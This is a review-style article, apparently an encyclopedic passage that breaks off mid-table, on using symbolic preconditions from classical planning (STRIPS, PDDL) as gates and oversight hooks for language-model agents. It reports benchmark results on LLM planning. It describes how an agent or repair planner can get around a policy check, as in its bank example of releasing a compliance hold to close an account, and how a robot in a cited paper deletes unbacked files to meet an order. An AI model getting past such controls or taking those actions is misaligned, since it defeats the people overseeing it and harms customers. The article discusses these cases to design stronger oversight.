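# Symbolic preconditions as a point of human oversight for language-model agents

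## Preconditions, states and plans in classical planning

A symbolic precondition is a condition that must hold before an action may run, written so that a program can test it. The idea comes from classical planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs can find a sequence of actions from a known starting situation to a goal. Planning researchers have described actions this way since the early 1970s. More recently, researchers have begun to attach the same descriptions to the actions of language models, so that an ordinary program can test an action before it runs. This interests people who supervise such systems, because the test happens at a known moment and can block the action.

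A *language agent* is a language model that acts on the world through *tool calls*. The model writes the name of a function and its arguments, say "close account A7 for customer Ana", and the surrounding software runs that function, which may be a database write, a shell command or a robot skill. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on keeping such agents safe, and starts from the fact that some of these actions cannot be undone, such as an unauthorized financial transaction. A call is only text until the software runs it, so a *gate*, a program that sits between the agent and the tool, can allow the call, refuse it or pass it to a person before it runs.

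The gate checks a call against preconditions and a state, two ideas from classical planning. In *ToolGate* (2026), every tool has a precondition and cannot run unless that precondition holds in a "trusted symbolic state", a typed record of verified entities and validated tool outputs. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) uses preconditions less strictly, to determine which tools the agent sees at each step, and the agent still chooses among them. Both that paper and *Contract2Tool* (2026), which treats each tool as a transition from one state to another, trace these ideas to the robot planner STRIPS and the planning language PDDL.

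### STRIPS and PDDL

STRIPS stands for STanford Research Institute Problem Solver. The robot it planned for was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, whose television camera shook so much in motion that the team named it Shakey, as Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recall. Shakey rolled between rooms and pushed boxes. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, represented its surroundings as a set of logical formulas, such as `ATR(a)` for "the robot is at a" and `AT(B, b)` for "box B is at b". An action description, or *operator*, had three parts. For pushing an object k from place m to place n they were:

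- precondition: `ATR(m)` and `AT(k, m)`, so robot and object are both at m
- delete list: `ATR(m)`, `AT(k, m)`
- add list: `ATR(n)`, `AT(k, n)`

The delete list contains the facts that the action makes false, and the add list contains those it makes true. Together they are the action's *effects*.

Cordell Green's earlier system described actions in pure logic and needed an explicit axiom for everything an action left unchanged. In *STRIPS*, a technical note that predates the finished program, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) give the example of a rule stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Researchers call the need for such rules the *frame problem*. STRIPS dealt with it by adopting the convention that anything the two lists do not mention stays the same.

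Any checker that uses add and delete lists inherits the weakness of that convention. If closing a bank account also cancels a standing payment, and the author of the description left that out, the checker will still list the payment as active. Looking back in 1993, Fikes and Nilsson called their own solution "vague and flawed". They also listed other simplifications in STRIPS, including the assumptions that only one action could occur at a time, that actions were effectively instantaneous, and that nothing changed except through the plan. The last assumption fails for a bank's database, because clerks and other programs write to it all day.

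In the 1971 design, applying an operator only edits the model of the world, while a separate "action routine" moves the robot. Similarly, a language agent's tools have one piece of software that describes an action, which a gate uses, and another that writes to the database. Somebody has to keep the two in agreement.

Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, for a planning competition, so that different planners could run on the same problems. A *domain* file holds the predicates and action descriptions, which together make up the *domain model*. A *problem* file holds the objects, initial state and goal. To delete a fact, the author writes its negation among the action's effects, since PDDL has no separate delete list. The full language also allows "or", "for all" and "there exists" in preconditions, but most planners support only the STRIPS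 subset or a small extension of it, according to the online guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*.

The 1971 program ran a theorem prover to find out whether a precondition followed from the model. Current formulations are simpler. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs*, give a compact one. A *fact*, or ground predicate, is a predicate with named things filled in, such as `owns(Ana, A7)`. A *symbolic state* s is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action a is applicable in s if

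Pre(a) ⊆ s

which means that every fact in the precondition is also in the state. Running the action produces the next state:

s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

Applying an action to a state removes the deleted facts, then puts in the added ones. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action is applicable in the state that the previous ones produced and the last state contains every goal fact.

PDDL also lets a precondition require that a fact be absent. If Pre⁺(a) is the set of facts that must be present and Pre⁻(a) is the set that must be absent, then action a is applicable in state s when Pre⁺(a) ⊆ s and Pre⁻(a) ∩ s = ∅.

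Testing one action is far less work than planning. Most planners begin by filling in every action with every possible combination of objects, and the list grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In the Agricola benchmark domain, Canonaco and colleagues counted an average of about 678,000 filled-in actions per task under the standard method. A gate checks a single call whose arguments the agent has already chosen, so it has to look up only a few facts.

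A state lists only the facts that are true. Under the *closed-world assumption*, any fact it does not list counts as false. This is the default in PDDL, and a domain has to declare `:open-world` to switch it off.

Under this assumption, a missing record makes a positive precondition fail and a negative one pass. If the bank verified Ana's identity but nobody recorded it, an action that requires `identity_verified(Ana)` cannot run. If someone placed a hold on account A7 but the hold never reached the checker's state, an action that requires `not on_hold(A7)` will pass. An author can reverse the default by requiring a positive fact such as `hold_check_passed(a)`, but then somebody must record a check for every account.

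### An account-closing example

A fictional bank's language agent can call three tools. The letter c stands for a customer, and a and b stand for two different accounts.

| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_identity(c)` | `document_received(c)` | `identity_verified(c)` | nothing |
| `transfer_all(c, a, b)` | `identity_verified(c)`, `owns(c, a)`, `owns(c, b)`, not `balance_zero(a)`, not `on_hold(a)` | `balance_zero(a)` | `balance_zero(b)` |
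| `close_account(c, a)` | `identity_verified(c)`, `owns(c, a)`, `balance_zero(a)`, not `on_hold(a)` | `closed(a)` | `owns(c, a)` |

Ana has sent in a document and wants to close account A7. She also owns A9, which is empty. The initial state is

s₀ = {`document_received(Ana)`, `owns(Ana, A7)`, `owns(Ana, A9)`, `balance_zero(A9)`}

and the goal is `closed(A7)`. By the closed-world assumption, A7 has money in it, neither account is on hold, and nobody has verified Ana's identity yet.

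A valid plan runs like this:

| Step | Test | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `verify_identity(Ana)` | Passes: the document is in s₀ | s₁ = s₀ plus `identity_verified(Ana)` |
| `transfer_all(Ana, A7, A9)` | Passes: Ana is verified and owns both accounts; A7 has money and no hold | s₂ = s₁ plus `balance_zero(A7)`, minus `balance_zero(A9)` |
| `close_account(Ana, A7)` | Passes: all four conditions hold in s₂ | s₃ = s₂ plus `closed(A7)`, minus `owns(Ana, A7)` |

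The last state contains `closed(A7)`, so the plan reaches its goal.

Swapping the last two of the same three calls makes the plan invalid, because the agent then tries to close the account before emptying it. Step one again produces s₁. At step two the checker looks in s₁ for the four conditions of `close_account(Ana, A7)`. Ana is verified, she owns the account and there is no hold, but `balance_zero(A7)` is missing. The call is therefore not applicable, no next state exists, and the plan fails. The checker can also report which fact caused the failure. If a gate skipped the refused call and let the agent continue, the transfer would go through and Ana would be left with an open, empty account.

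Testing every call against the initial state is not enough either. The agent could have closed A9 in s₁, when it was empty, but it cannot do so after the transfer, because the transfer deleted `balance_zero(A9)`. Plan validators such as VAL automate this state-by-state check.

### What a planner does with an unmet precondition

A gate treats an unmet precondition as a reason to say no. STRIPS treated it as the next thing to work on. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, lay out the "inner loop" of the program in four steps:

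1. Take a subgoal and try to prove it from the current model. If the proof succeeds, go to step 4.
2. Otherwise, choose an operator whose add list would let the proof continue.
3. Make that operator's precondition the new subgoal and return to step 1.
4. If the proved subgoal is the main goal, stop. If not, apply the operator whose precondition has just been proved, and return to step 1 with the resulting model.

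In their example the robot is in room R1, a box is in the neighboring room R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. The model offers no proof that a box is there. Pushing the box through the connecting door would add the missing fact, but the push requires the robot to be in the room with the box, so "robot in R2" becomes a subgoal. Going through the door would achieve that, and its precondition already holds. The finished plan is to go through the door and push the box back. (The same paper stores finished plans in *triangle tables*, which a second program uses to monitor their execution.)

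This loop finds the valid plan for the bank example without help. It starts from the goal `closed(A7)` and selects `close_account`, which achieves it. Two facts in that action's precondition do not yet hold, so the loop selects `verify_identity` and `transfer_all` to make them true.

Suppose A7 is on hold because the bank's compliance department is investigating it, and the agent has a fourth tool, `release_hold(a)`, which has no precondition and deletes `on_hold(a)`. The loop treats "not on hold" as another subgoal and finds the tool that achieves it. The resulting plan verifies Ana, releases the hold, moves the money and closes the account. This plan is valid by the formulas above, but it defeats the purpose of the hold. A language agent does not run the STRIPS loop, but it can arrive at the same plan if it learns that a hold is the obstacle and has a tool for removing holds.

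Planning researchers came to distinguish conditions a planner should try to achieve from conditions that should rule an action out, mainly to reduce search. Ghallab and colleagues show how a domain's author might annotate an action that moves a briefcase. The condition that the briefcase is at its starting place is "achievable", so a planner may add steps to bring it about. The condition that the start and the destination differ is a "filter", and a planner should drop any action that fails it. *The Use of Condition Types to Restrict Search in an AI Planner* (Tate and colleagues, 1994) describes a range of such types, which a domain's author uses to give information to a general-purpose planner.

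In PDDL, though, these labels are advisory, and a planner can ignore them. They would not protect the hold even if the planner followed them, because the agent could still call `release_hold`. To protect the hold, `release_hold` itself needs a precondition, such as `release_approved(a)`, that none of the agent's own tools can make true. Anyone writing a precondition for oversight therefore has to check the add and delete lists of every other action for unintended ways the agent could satisfy it.

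### Possible and permitted

Ghallab and colleagues meant PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain, including which actions are possible. The word fits Shakey because a robot cannot push a box unless they are in the same room. If the description were wrong and the robot tried anyway, the attempt would fail without anything having to block it.

The bank's database does not resist in this way. It will accept a write that marks A7 as closed whether or not anyone has verified Ana's identity. Banking software might reject the closing of an account with money in it, but `identity_verified(c)` and `not on_hold(a)` are preconditions because the bank's rules require them. They are *policy preconditions*, which state when an action is permitted rather than when it is possible. The formula Pre(a) ⊆ s does not distinguish the two kinds, but ignoring them has different consequences. An agent that ignores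 a physical precondition gets an error, whereas an action that violates a policy precondition succeeds, and the result may not show that anything was wrong. Human oversight is mostly concerned with policy preconditions, while planning research has mostly studied physical ones.

One early exception was *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), which describes a software robot that is ordered to bring disk use below 90% and obeys by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. Weld and Etzioni proposed a constraint, `dont-disturb(C)`, that takes priority over human orders. A plan satisfies it if every instance of C that is true at the start remains true after each action. If C is the condition that an item either exists as a file or is on tape, the planner may not delete an unarchived file. It can archive the file first or look for another way to free up space, and if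 neither works, it must refuse the order. The constraint covers only new violations, so a private file that was already readable at the start can stay readable.

PDDL took up the idea in 1998 as "safety constraints", with the same backup example, but in a weaker form. A plan could break a constraint along the way as long as the constraint held again at the end. This does not prevent harm that happens in between, such as when an agent exposes customer records for a minute and then hides them again. According to the International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers*, the subset of the language drawn up for the 2000 competition left out safety constraints, among other features that competitors had not used, and all later extensions build on that subset. Constraints on the whole course of a plan returned with PDDL 3.0 for the 2006 competition. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz,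 Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies the simpler case of a condition that must stay false throughout a plan, and develops techniques for recognizing states from which a planner can no longer avoid it. Planning therefore has ways to express what must not happen, but they arrived late and are not part of the basic action description that recent work on tool calls has borrowed.

Another line of research keeps permission out of the action description. In 2008, Gelfond and Lobo published a policy language whose rules take the form "permitted(e) if condition" or "not permitted(e) if condition", where e is an action. It also has rules for obligations, and for defaults that allow exceptions. A separate description of the environment contains the preconditions and effects of actions. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) extends this language and illustrates it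 with a self-driving agent. In the example, the domain description includes the car's physical ability to roll over a stop sign, and a policy rule forbids the car from doing so.

This separation lets a compliance officer read and change the policy without touching the model of how the tools work, and it lets the framework identify the rule that an action broke. At least when the policy is unambiguous, the framework also classifies single actions as explicitly permitted, explicitly prohibited, or "underspecified", meaning that the rules don't determine whether the action is allowed. A plain precondition test returns only yes or no, so in a situation that its author didn't anticipate, the answer still depends only on the listed facts. Underspecified actions are natural candidates for human review.

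Tummala and Inclezan also let an agent break rules, with a penalty of one to three points per violation. When no compliant plan reaches an important goal, such as a rescue, the agent may pick the plan with the lowest total penalty. There is a reasonable case for this in emergencies, but it lets the agent decide whether to break a rule, whereas an unmet precondition at a gate stops the call however much the agent stands to gain.

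### Auditing and blocking

An *oversight hook* is a fixed point in an agent's operation where a person can inspect, record or stop an action. A precondition check can serve as one for blocking or auditing. *Blocking* means that a failed check, or a person who sees the failure, stops the tool call from running. *Auditing* means that the gate that runs the check records what it did, so that someone can examine the record, perhaps weeks later. Dantas and colleagues classify the methods in their review partly by whether checking happens before, during or after execution. Blocking has to happen before the tool runs, which matters most for irreversible actions.

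The gate needs the current state and a fraction of a second to block the early attempt to close A7. For someone to audit that decision later, the gate must also store the call and its arguments, the facts it looked up, the version of the precondition in force and the verdict. An auditor can then rerun the test by hand and see that `balance_zero(A7)` was missing. If the log left out the facts as they stood at the time, the auditor could tell only that the gate refused something.

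Calls that went through need the same record, because auditing can catch errors that blocking cannot. Suppose the compliance department froze A7 on Monday, the hold was never added to the gate's state, and the agent closed the account on Tuesday. The gate ran its test correctly but could not detect the missing hold. An auditor who compares the log with the department's files will find the error, but only after the money has moved.

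## Combining language models with symbolic planners

A classical planner needs someone to write the domain, starting state and goal in PDDL, and then returns either a valid plan or nothing. A language model accepts a request in ordinary English and almost always answers, but the answer may not be a valid plan. Researchers have divided the work between the two in several ways, mostly hoping to complete more tasks. Each division puts the precondition check in a different place, so what a human overseer can inspect also differs.

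| Division of labor | What goes in | What comes out | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model translates, a planner plans | A request in words, a domain model | A plan, or nothing | The plan is valid for the goal the model wrote |
| The model proposes, checkers criticize | A task, checkers with their own rules | The first plan that passes every checker | An accepted plan breaks none of those rules |
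| The model plans, a program reports unmet preconditions | A task in words, preconditions for each skill | Steps, with repairs where one failed | No step runs while its precondition is unmet |
| A symbolic layer filters the model's plan | Proposed actions, a tracked state | Each action, a refusal or a repair | The same, as far as the tracked state is accurate |

All four guarantees assume that the action descriptions are right and that the recorded state matches the world.

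### The model translates and a planner plans

In LLM+P (Bo Liu and colleagues, 2023), the language model translates a problem from English into PDDL and a classical planner solves it, so the language model never chooses an action. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of translation as a dominant approach in research on language models and PDDL. Somebody still has to supply the domain model, although in some systems a language model writes that too.

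The planner guarantees that its plan will achieve the goal it was given, but that goal may not be what the user meant. Suppose Ana asks the bank to close "my old account", meaning A7, and the model writes the goal `closed(A9)`. The planner will find a valid two-step plan that verifies Ana's identity and then closes A9. She owns A9 and it is empty, so every precondition holds and the bank closes the wrong account. A plan validator cannot catch the mistake, because it tests the plan against the same wrong goal.

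Models now translate goals into PDDL fairly well. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. Each model translated more than 92% of them correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The remaining errors came from ambiguous language and from limits in what the domain could represent. Newer models may well do better, but even a model that was perfect at PDDL would have to ask Ana which account she meant.

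A translation can also leave out parts of the request. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared its own system with LLM+P and one other published method on household tasks. Both published methods produced valid plans, but these plans touched only 61% to 77% of the objects that the tasks involved, against 87% to 88% for the new system with the same models. The comparison deserves some caution because the researchers were testing their own system against competitors. Still, we would expect this result if the model wrote only part of the request into the goal.

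This arrangement helps with oversight because a goal is short. A bank employee can compare `closed(A7)` with Ana's message before the planner starts, which is much easier than reading a forty-step plan.

Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, reverse the arrangement. A PDDL planner orders a trip's bookings, and a language agent carries out each one. The agent can use details missing from the planner's model, such as the traveler's budget or the hotel's check-in time. In their case study, the more serious failures were bookings that went through but conflicted with the plan, so a separate module checks the state after every booking and replans if necessary. The planner's guarantee covers only its own actions. A plan that contains "book a flight" is valid whichever flight the agent buys, so an overseer who wants to control the purchase has to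 check the tool call that makes it.

### The model proposes and a checker criticizes

The second arrangement, LLM-Modulo, comes from a 2024 position paper in which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can't plan but can help with planning. The model proposes a plan and outside checkers test it. If a checker finds a fault, the next prompt describes it and the model tries again. The checkers must be *sound*, meaning they never accept a plan that breaks the rules they encode. A poor model can therefore slow the process or prevent it from ever producing an acceptable plan, but it can't get a plan that breaks those rules accepted.

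Göbel and colleagues review earlier experiments in which asking a model to criticize its own plan did not improve the results. The gains from repeated prompting in these experiments came from drawing more samples until an outside verifier accepted one.

Even mid-sized models can do very well on simple problems when a real validator checks their plans. *EvoPlan* (2026) tests this approach on Blocksworld, a standard domain in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. The model only proposes and repairs plans, and the plan validator VAL determines whether they are valid. With either Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-120b, both open models, the system solved 99.7% to 100% of the ordinary problems.

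A checker is sound only relative to its rules, so a sound checker would still accept the plan that releases the hold on A7 if no rule forbids the release.

Validators can also help to train a model. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, first trained a very small model, Qwen-3-1.7B, to imitate plans from ten planning domains. It then produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains. In two domains missing from its training, it produced none. In a second experiment the model wrote several plans for each problem, VAL tested them, and each verdict became a reward:

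- +1.0 for a valid plan that reaches the goal
- +0.1 for a well-formed plan that misses the goal
- −0.1 for a plan that fails on an unmet precondition
- 0 for a syntax error or other failure

Performance leveled off after about half as many passes over the training data as with imitation alone. The score in the two unseen domains stayed at zero.

The reward did not make the model a reliable planner, since roughly one plan in five was still invalid even in familiar domains. A bank that trained its agent this way would still need the check at run time. Such training also rewards any plan the validator accepts, including one that passes only because the domain's author forgot a rule. If the bank then used the same domain model for its run-time check, the check would accept the same flawed plans that the training had rewarded.

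### Unmet preconditions go back to the model

*CAPE*, by Raman, Cohen and colleagues, has the language model plan in words, one step at a time. A second model matches each step to the robot's nearest skill, and a program tests that skill's preconditions. If a precondition fails, the program adds a sentence about the failure to the prompt. In one example, the model proposes walking to a pair of shoes while the robot is sitting down. The program adds "I am sitting down" to the prompt, and the model then proposes standing up first. The planning model receives only these errors, not the list of preconditions.

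CAPE was tested on 100 household tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome, using models of GPT-3's generation. Human annotators judged whether each plan accomplished its task. The best version of CAPE produced correct plans 49.63% of the time, compared with 28.89% for the main baseline, SayCan, a robot planner that scores every available skill by the probability the language model assigns it and by whether the robot can perform it now. But a much simpler method, which gave the model no feedback, reached 38.15%, so the fairer estimate of CAPE's gain is about 11 points.

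Telling the model why a step had failed made little difference in the simulator when the prompt contained no worked examples. When the model was told only "task failed", 41.11% of its plans were correct, compared with 42.59% when it was told which precondition was unmet. On a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the same change raised correctness from 18.33% to 31.67%, though that test covered only 12 combinations of task and room.

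A precondition check can ensure that each step is allowed without bringing the task closer to completion. Raman and colleagues gave SayCan a perfect feasibility test by letting it use the simulator's own precondition checks. Every step it chose was executable, but it produced fewer correct plans than the method with no feedback. They explain that SayCan often got stuck because the model rated the one action that would have removed an obstacle as less likely than other feasible actions.

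An auditor can read a plain-language error message without knowing PDDL. The agent can also learn from it which fact to change. That is the message's purpose for a robot on a chair, but at the bank it would point the agent toward `release_hold`.

### A symbolic layer filters the plan

*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera et al., 2025) describes SCLPlan, a robot planner that combines several of these ideas. A human expert writes the actions in PDDL. At each turn, the language model states the goal in PDDL and a classical planner tries to reach it. If the planner finds no plan, or a step goes wrong, the language model picks the next action in natural language, and the system checks that action's preconditions before running it.

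They measured what each part contributes on three sets of tasks: 134 from the text-based household benchmark ALFWorld, 16 harder ones of their own in a simulated home, and 10 on a real Spot robot. The figures are the share of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Language model | Model alone | With precondition check | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o | 61.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o-mini | 35.1% | 81.3% | 99.3% |
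| Simulated home | GPT-4o | 31.2% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Simulated home | GPT-4o-mini | 6.2% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Spot robot | GPT-4o | 50% | 70% | 100% |

The classical planner alone completed 3 of the 10 robot tasks. In the simulated home, it found a complete plan in under 2% of attempts, because requests such as "make me coffee" did not match any action in the domain. Most of the improvement in the simulated home came from the precondition check.

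These are large gains, but the table measures automatic repair as well as refusal. To check a precondition, the system uses the classical planner to find a plan that would make it true. If that plan has no steps, the precondition already holds and the action runs. Otherwise the robot carries out the plan and then runs the action. With GPT-4o on ALFWorld and no planner for the overall goal, 23% of the model's proposals were invalid, and the system repaired 70% of those. This is the same loop as in STRIPS, and at the bank it would get around the hold on A7 in the same way.

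SAGE, by Bui and colleagues, is closer to a plain gate. About 250 lines of hand-written Python track where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. To pick something up, for example, the robot must have found an object and have its hand free. When an action fails its test, the program reports the kind of violation, and the language model rewrites only the remaining steps of the current subgoal.

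In tests of four models on 38 simulated household tasks, the gate blocked 206 actions before they reached the robot. It helped most with a planner that wrote its whole plan in a single call, raising the share of steps that the simulator accepted by 10.7 percentage points. Three planners with more structure gained between 1.6 and 8.1 points, but none of those gains was statistically significant. On an independent benchmark, the gate raised the share of executable plans by almost 4 points for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and lowered it by 1.5 points for a model with 14 billion. It did not change how often the plans were correct. Bui and colleagues therefore present the gate as a safety layer for planners that lack a check, not as a general way to improve accuracy.

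The paper describes the blocked actions as unsafe, which is fair for a robot arm reaching for a potato inside a closed refrigerator. But the preconditions are all physical, and none of the 250 lines concerns what the robot is permitted to do in somebody's home. The gate's low computing overhead does carry over to oversight. It took 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a small onboard computer, and it never calls a language model.

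### Language models with no planner

How much help a model needs depends heavily on the model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and deliberately left out models trained for long reasoning. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results describe systems about two years behind the current ones. The study's design is still the most careful of its kind, because it checked every action in all 1,800 episodes against a hidden PDDL model.

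The models received 50 tasks in plain English, 10 of which had no solution. In the offline version, a model wrote out a complete plan. In the online version, it acted through tools and could check the current state at any time, but a single action with an unmet precondition ended the episode. Every model did worse online, although that version is in principle no harder, since an agent can work out the whole plan from the task and then carry it out. The best offline combination, GPT-4o with a prompt to reason step by step, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%). The best online agent, also GPT-4o, solved 16 (40%).

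The online agents queried the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when in doubt and warned that an inapplicable action would end the episode. Unmet preconditions accounted for 84% of the online failures. The researchers also tried a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, but precondition violations still ended 66% of episodes, compared with 67% without it. They conclude that a sound validator should intercept inapplicable actions and that the model should not decide whether to monitor itself.

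The models did worst on the unsolvable tasks, recognizing them in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). When an online agent missed one, it usually ended up attempting an action whose precondition did not hold. This matters for policy preconditions, which are meant to make some tasks unsolvable. If A7 is on hold and only a person can release it, the agent should stop and say so, but these agents would mostly have kept trying.

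Newer models still do this to some extent. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes tasks that an agent cannot complete, and GPT-5 was the most robust model on them. But the models in general were much better at detecting stated contradictions than at detecting missing information that they needed, and when information was missing, they often made something up.

Göbel and colleagues compared a language model with a planner on 102 Blocksworld problems, allowing three minutes for each. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved 85.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 63.7% when it wrote complete plans and tried again after each invalid one. It solved 66.7% when it could step through a simulation and see the state after every action, but it used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. The researchers chose Haiku, the small model in its family, to limit costs, so these results are weak evidence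 of what the best models can do.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested much stronger language models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, some with hundreds of objects, and gave each model one attempt per problem. VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. In a second round, they replaced all names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

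| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro thus beat a winner of the 2023 competition, two model generations after GPT-4.1 had solved 20 problems. Gemini solved all 45 problems in a domain about collecting spanners, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 of 45 in one about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. It also needs far more computing power than Scorpion Maidu. In four of the eight domains, Gemini recognized the familiar puzzle behind the random names, so memory may have helped it there. In the other four, however, it solved only seven fewer problems in the second round than in the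 first.

Google has since released Gemini 4, and OpenAI has released GPT-6. Evidence on how the newest models plan comes mostly from tasks other than PDDL. GPT-6 Astra ranks first on *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles, with an average planning score of 49.8%. It scored 81.9% on the easy puzzles, compared with 99.9% for people. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) is closer to what office agents do, because a model has to navigate a very large set of tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77% of its tasks, and most other models completed less than 60%. The best models can now compete with classical planners on classical planning problems, but they still make mistakes on all of these tests.

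### From competence to oversight

The original argument for a symbolic layer was that language models could not plan. That argument still holds for small models, such as those that run on board a robot, but for the strongest models it is much weaker than it was in 2024 and will probably weaken further. SAGE's gate helped less when planners made fewer mistakes, so if the only purpose of a precondition check were to avoid failed actions, developers could reasonably expect to drop it one day.

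One reason to keep the symbolic check is that a model with a high success rate can still fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems. Unlike a classical planner, which returns nothing when it fails, a model can return an invalid plan that looks valid. Corrêa and colleagues could identify the invalid ones only because VAL tested every plan. As errors become rarer, people have less reason to read every plan closely, but a program can still test them all with very little computation.

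The other reason concerns permission. Every benchmark above scores physical preconditions or finished tasks. Models get better at these because mistakes make them fail, but an agent can break a policy precondition and still finish its task. Being good at planning also doesn't make an agent follow rules. Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting robot planned quite competently, and a better planner is more likely to find the roundabout route through `release_hold`. On this view, policy preconditions become more important as models improve.

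A model clever enough to find that route may also be able to follow the bank's rules when they are in its prompt, and most of the evidence to the contrary comes from older models. But a rule in a prompt works only through the model's reading of it, which can depend on wording. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names of predicates and actions in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens and left the problems otherwise unchanged. The share of valid plans from Qwen 2.5-72B, another older model, fell from 67.5% to 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss in the same test was much smaller, which suggests that this weakness is fading. A gate does not have this weakness, because its result does not depend on what the predicates are called.

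Using the precondition check for oversight changes what a good design looks like. Systems built for competence try to satisfy unmet preconditions, and the better they do this, the higher they score. SCLPlan's repairs are a success by that measure. An overseer needs some blocked actions to stay blocked, so the repair planner should never be given the goal of satisfying a precondition that only a person may satisfy.

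## Where preconditions come from and who can check them

The guarantees described so far all hold only if the action descriptions are right. At Ana's bank, somebody has to turn every rule on closing accounts into conditions such as `identity_verified(c)` and `not on_hold(a)`. An expert can write these conditions by hand, a language model can translate them from a policy manual, or a program can learn them by observing which actions go wrong.

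SCLPlan and SAGE, the two robot systems that filter a model's plan, use hand-written rules. Writing the rules for Soteria, a system that checks whole plans, took only a few hours per domain. Someone has to revise the rules whenever the policy or the tools change.

An expert can make the rules easier to audit by recording where each one came from. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) does this for tools in several agent benchmarks. Most conditions in its files quote the text that supports them and cite its file and line, and a program confirms that the quotation appears there. If no text supports a condition, a flag marks it as its author's own assumption. A bank could do the same with its policy manual, so that an auditor could go from `not on_hold(a)` to the paragraph that requires it. The program can't check whether the condition matches the paragraph's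 meaning, so a person still has to compare the two.

### Translating policy text

A bank with a long policy manual has good reason to have a language model write the preconditions. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt, in which GPT-4 wrote PDDL descriptions of 41 actions in three domains. GPT-4 received a description of the domain and of one action at a time, and returned that action's parameters, preconditions and effects. It had to explain each predicate it invented in English, and could reuse it for later actions. The researchers then repeated the process with the full list of predicates, because GPT-4 sometimes missed a precondition until another action had introduced the relevant predicate. For instance, it might overlook that a piece of furniture can be closed until it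 had described the action of opening one.

The researchers corrected errors in the drafts in two ways. The validator VAL reported syntax errors. People read an English rendering of each action and pointed out factual errors, such as missing effects, and GPT-4 changed the PDDL accordingly. The corrected models were good enough to solve 48 difficult planning tasks.

VAL could not have done the second job. Suppose the bank's manual forbids closing an account while *any* of the customer's accounts is on hold, and the model writes `not on_hold(a)`, which checks only the account being closed. The file parses, a planner finds plans with it, and VAL accepts those plans. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the precondition with the manual.

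*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measures this gap between valid syntax and right meaning. Its benchmark contains 145,918 planning problems in three simple domains, each with an English description and a correct PDDL file. To compare a model's file with the correct one, a program turns both into graphs of objects and facts, adds any goal facts left implicit, and tests whether the graphs match, so two files can look different and still count as the same problem. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model tested, a version of Gemma 2 27B that the researchers had trained for the task, reached 34.2%.

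This range is now routinely cited, and Dantas and colleagues use it to argue that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. But in Planetarium, the models received a finished domain file, preconditions included, and wrote only the objects, the initial state and the goal, so the benchmark did not test their ability to write preconditions. Many errors also came from the models adding object types to domains that have none, and scores rose considerably when the comparison ignored this.

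The models are also old. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to three attempts each and feedback between attempts.

| Model | Year of test | Files with the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 24.8% |
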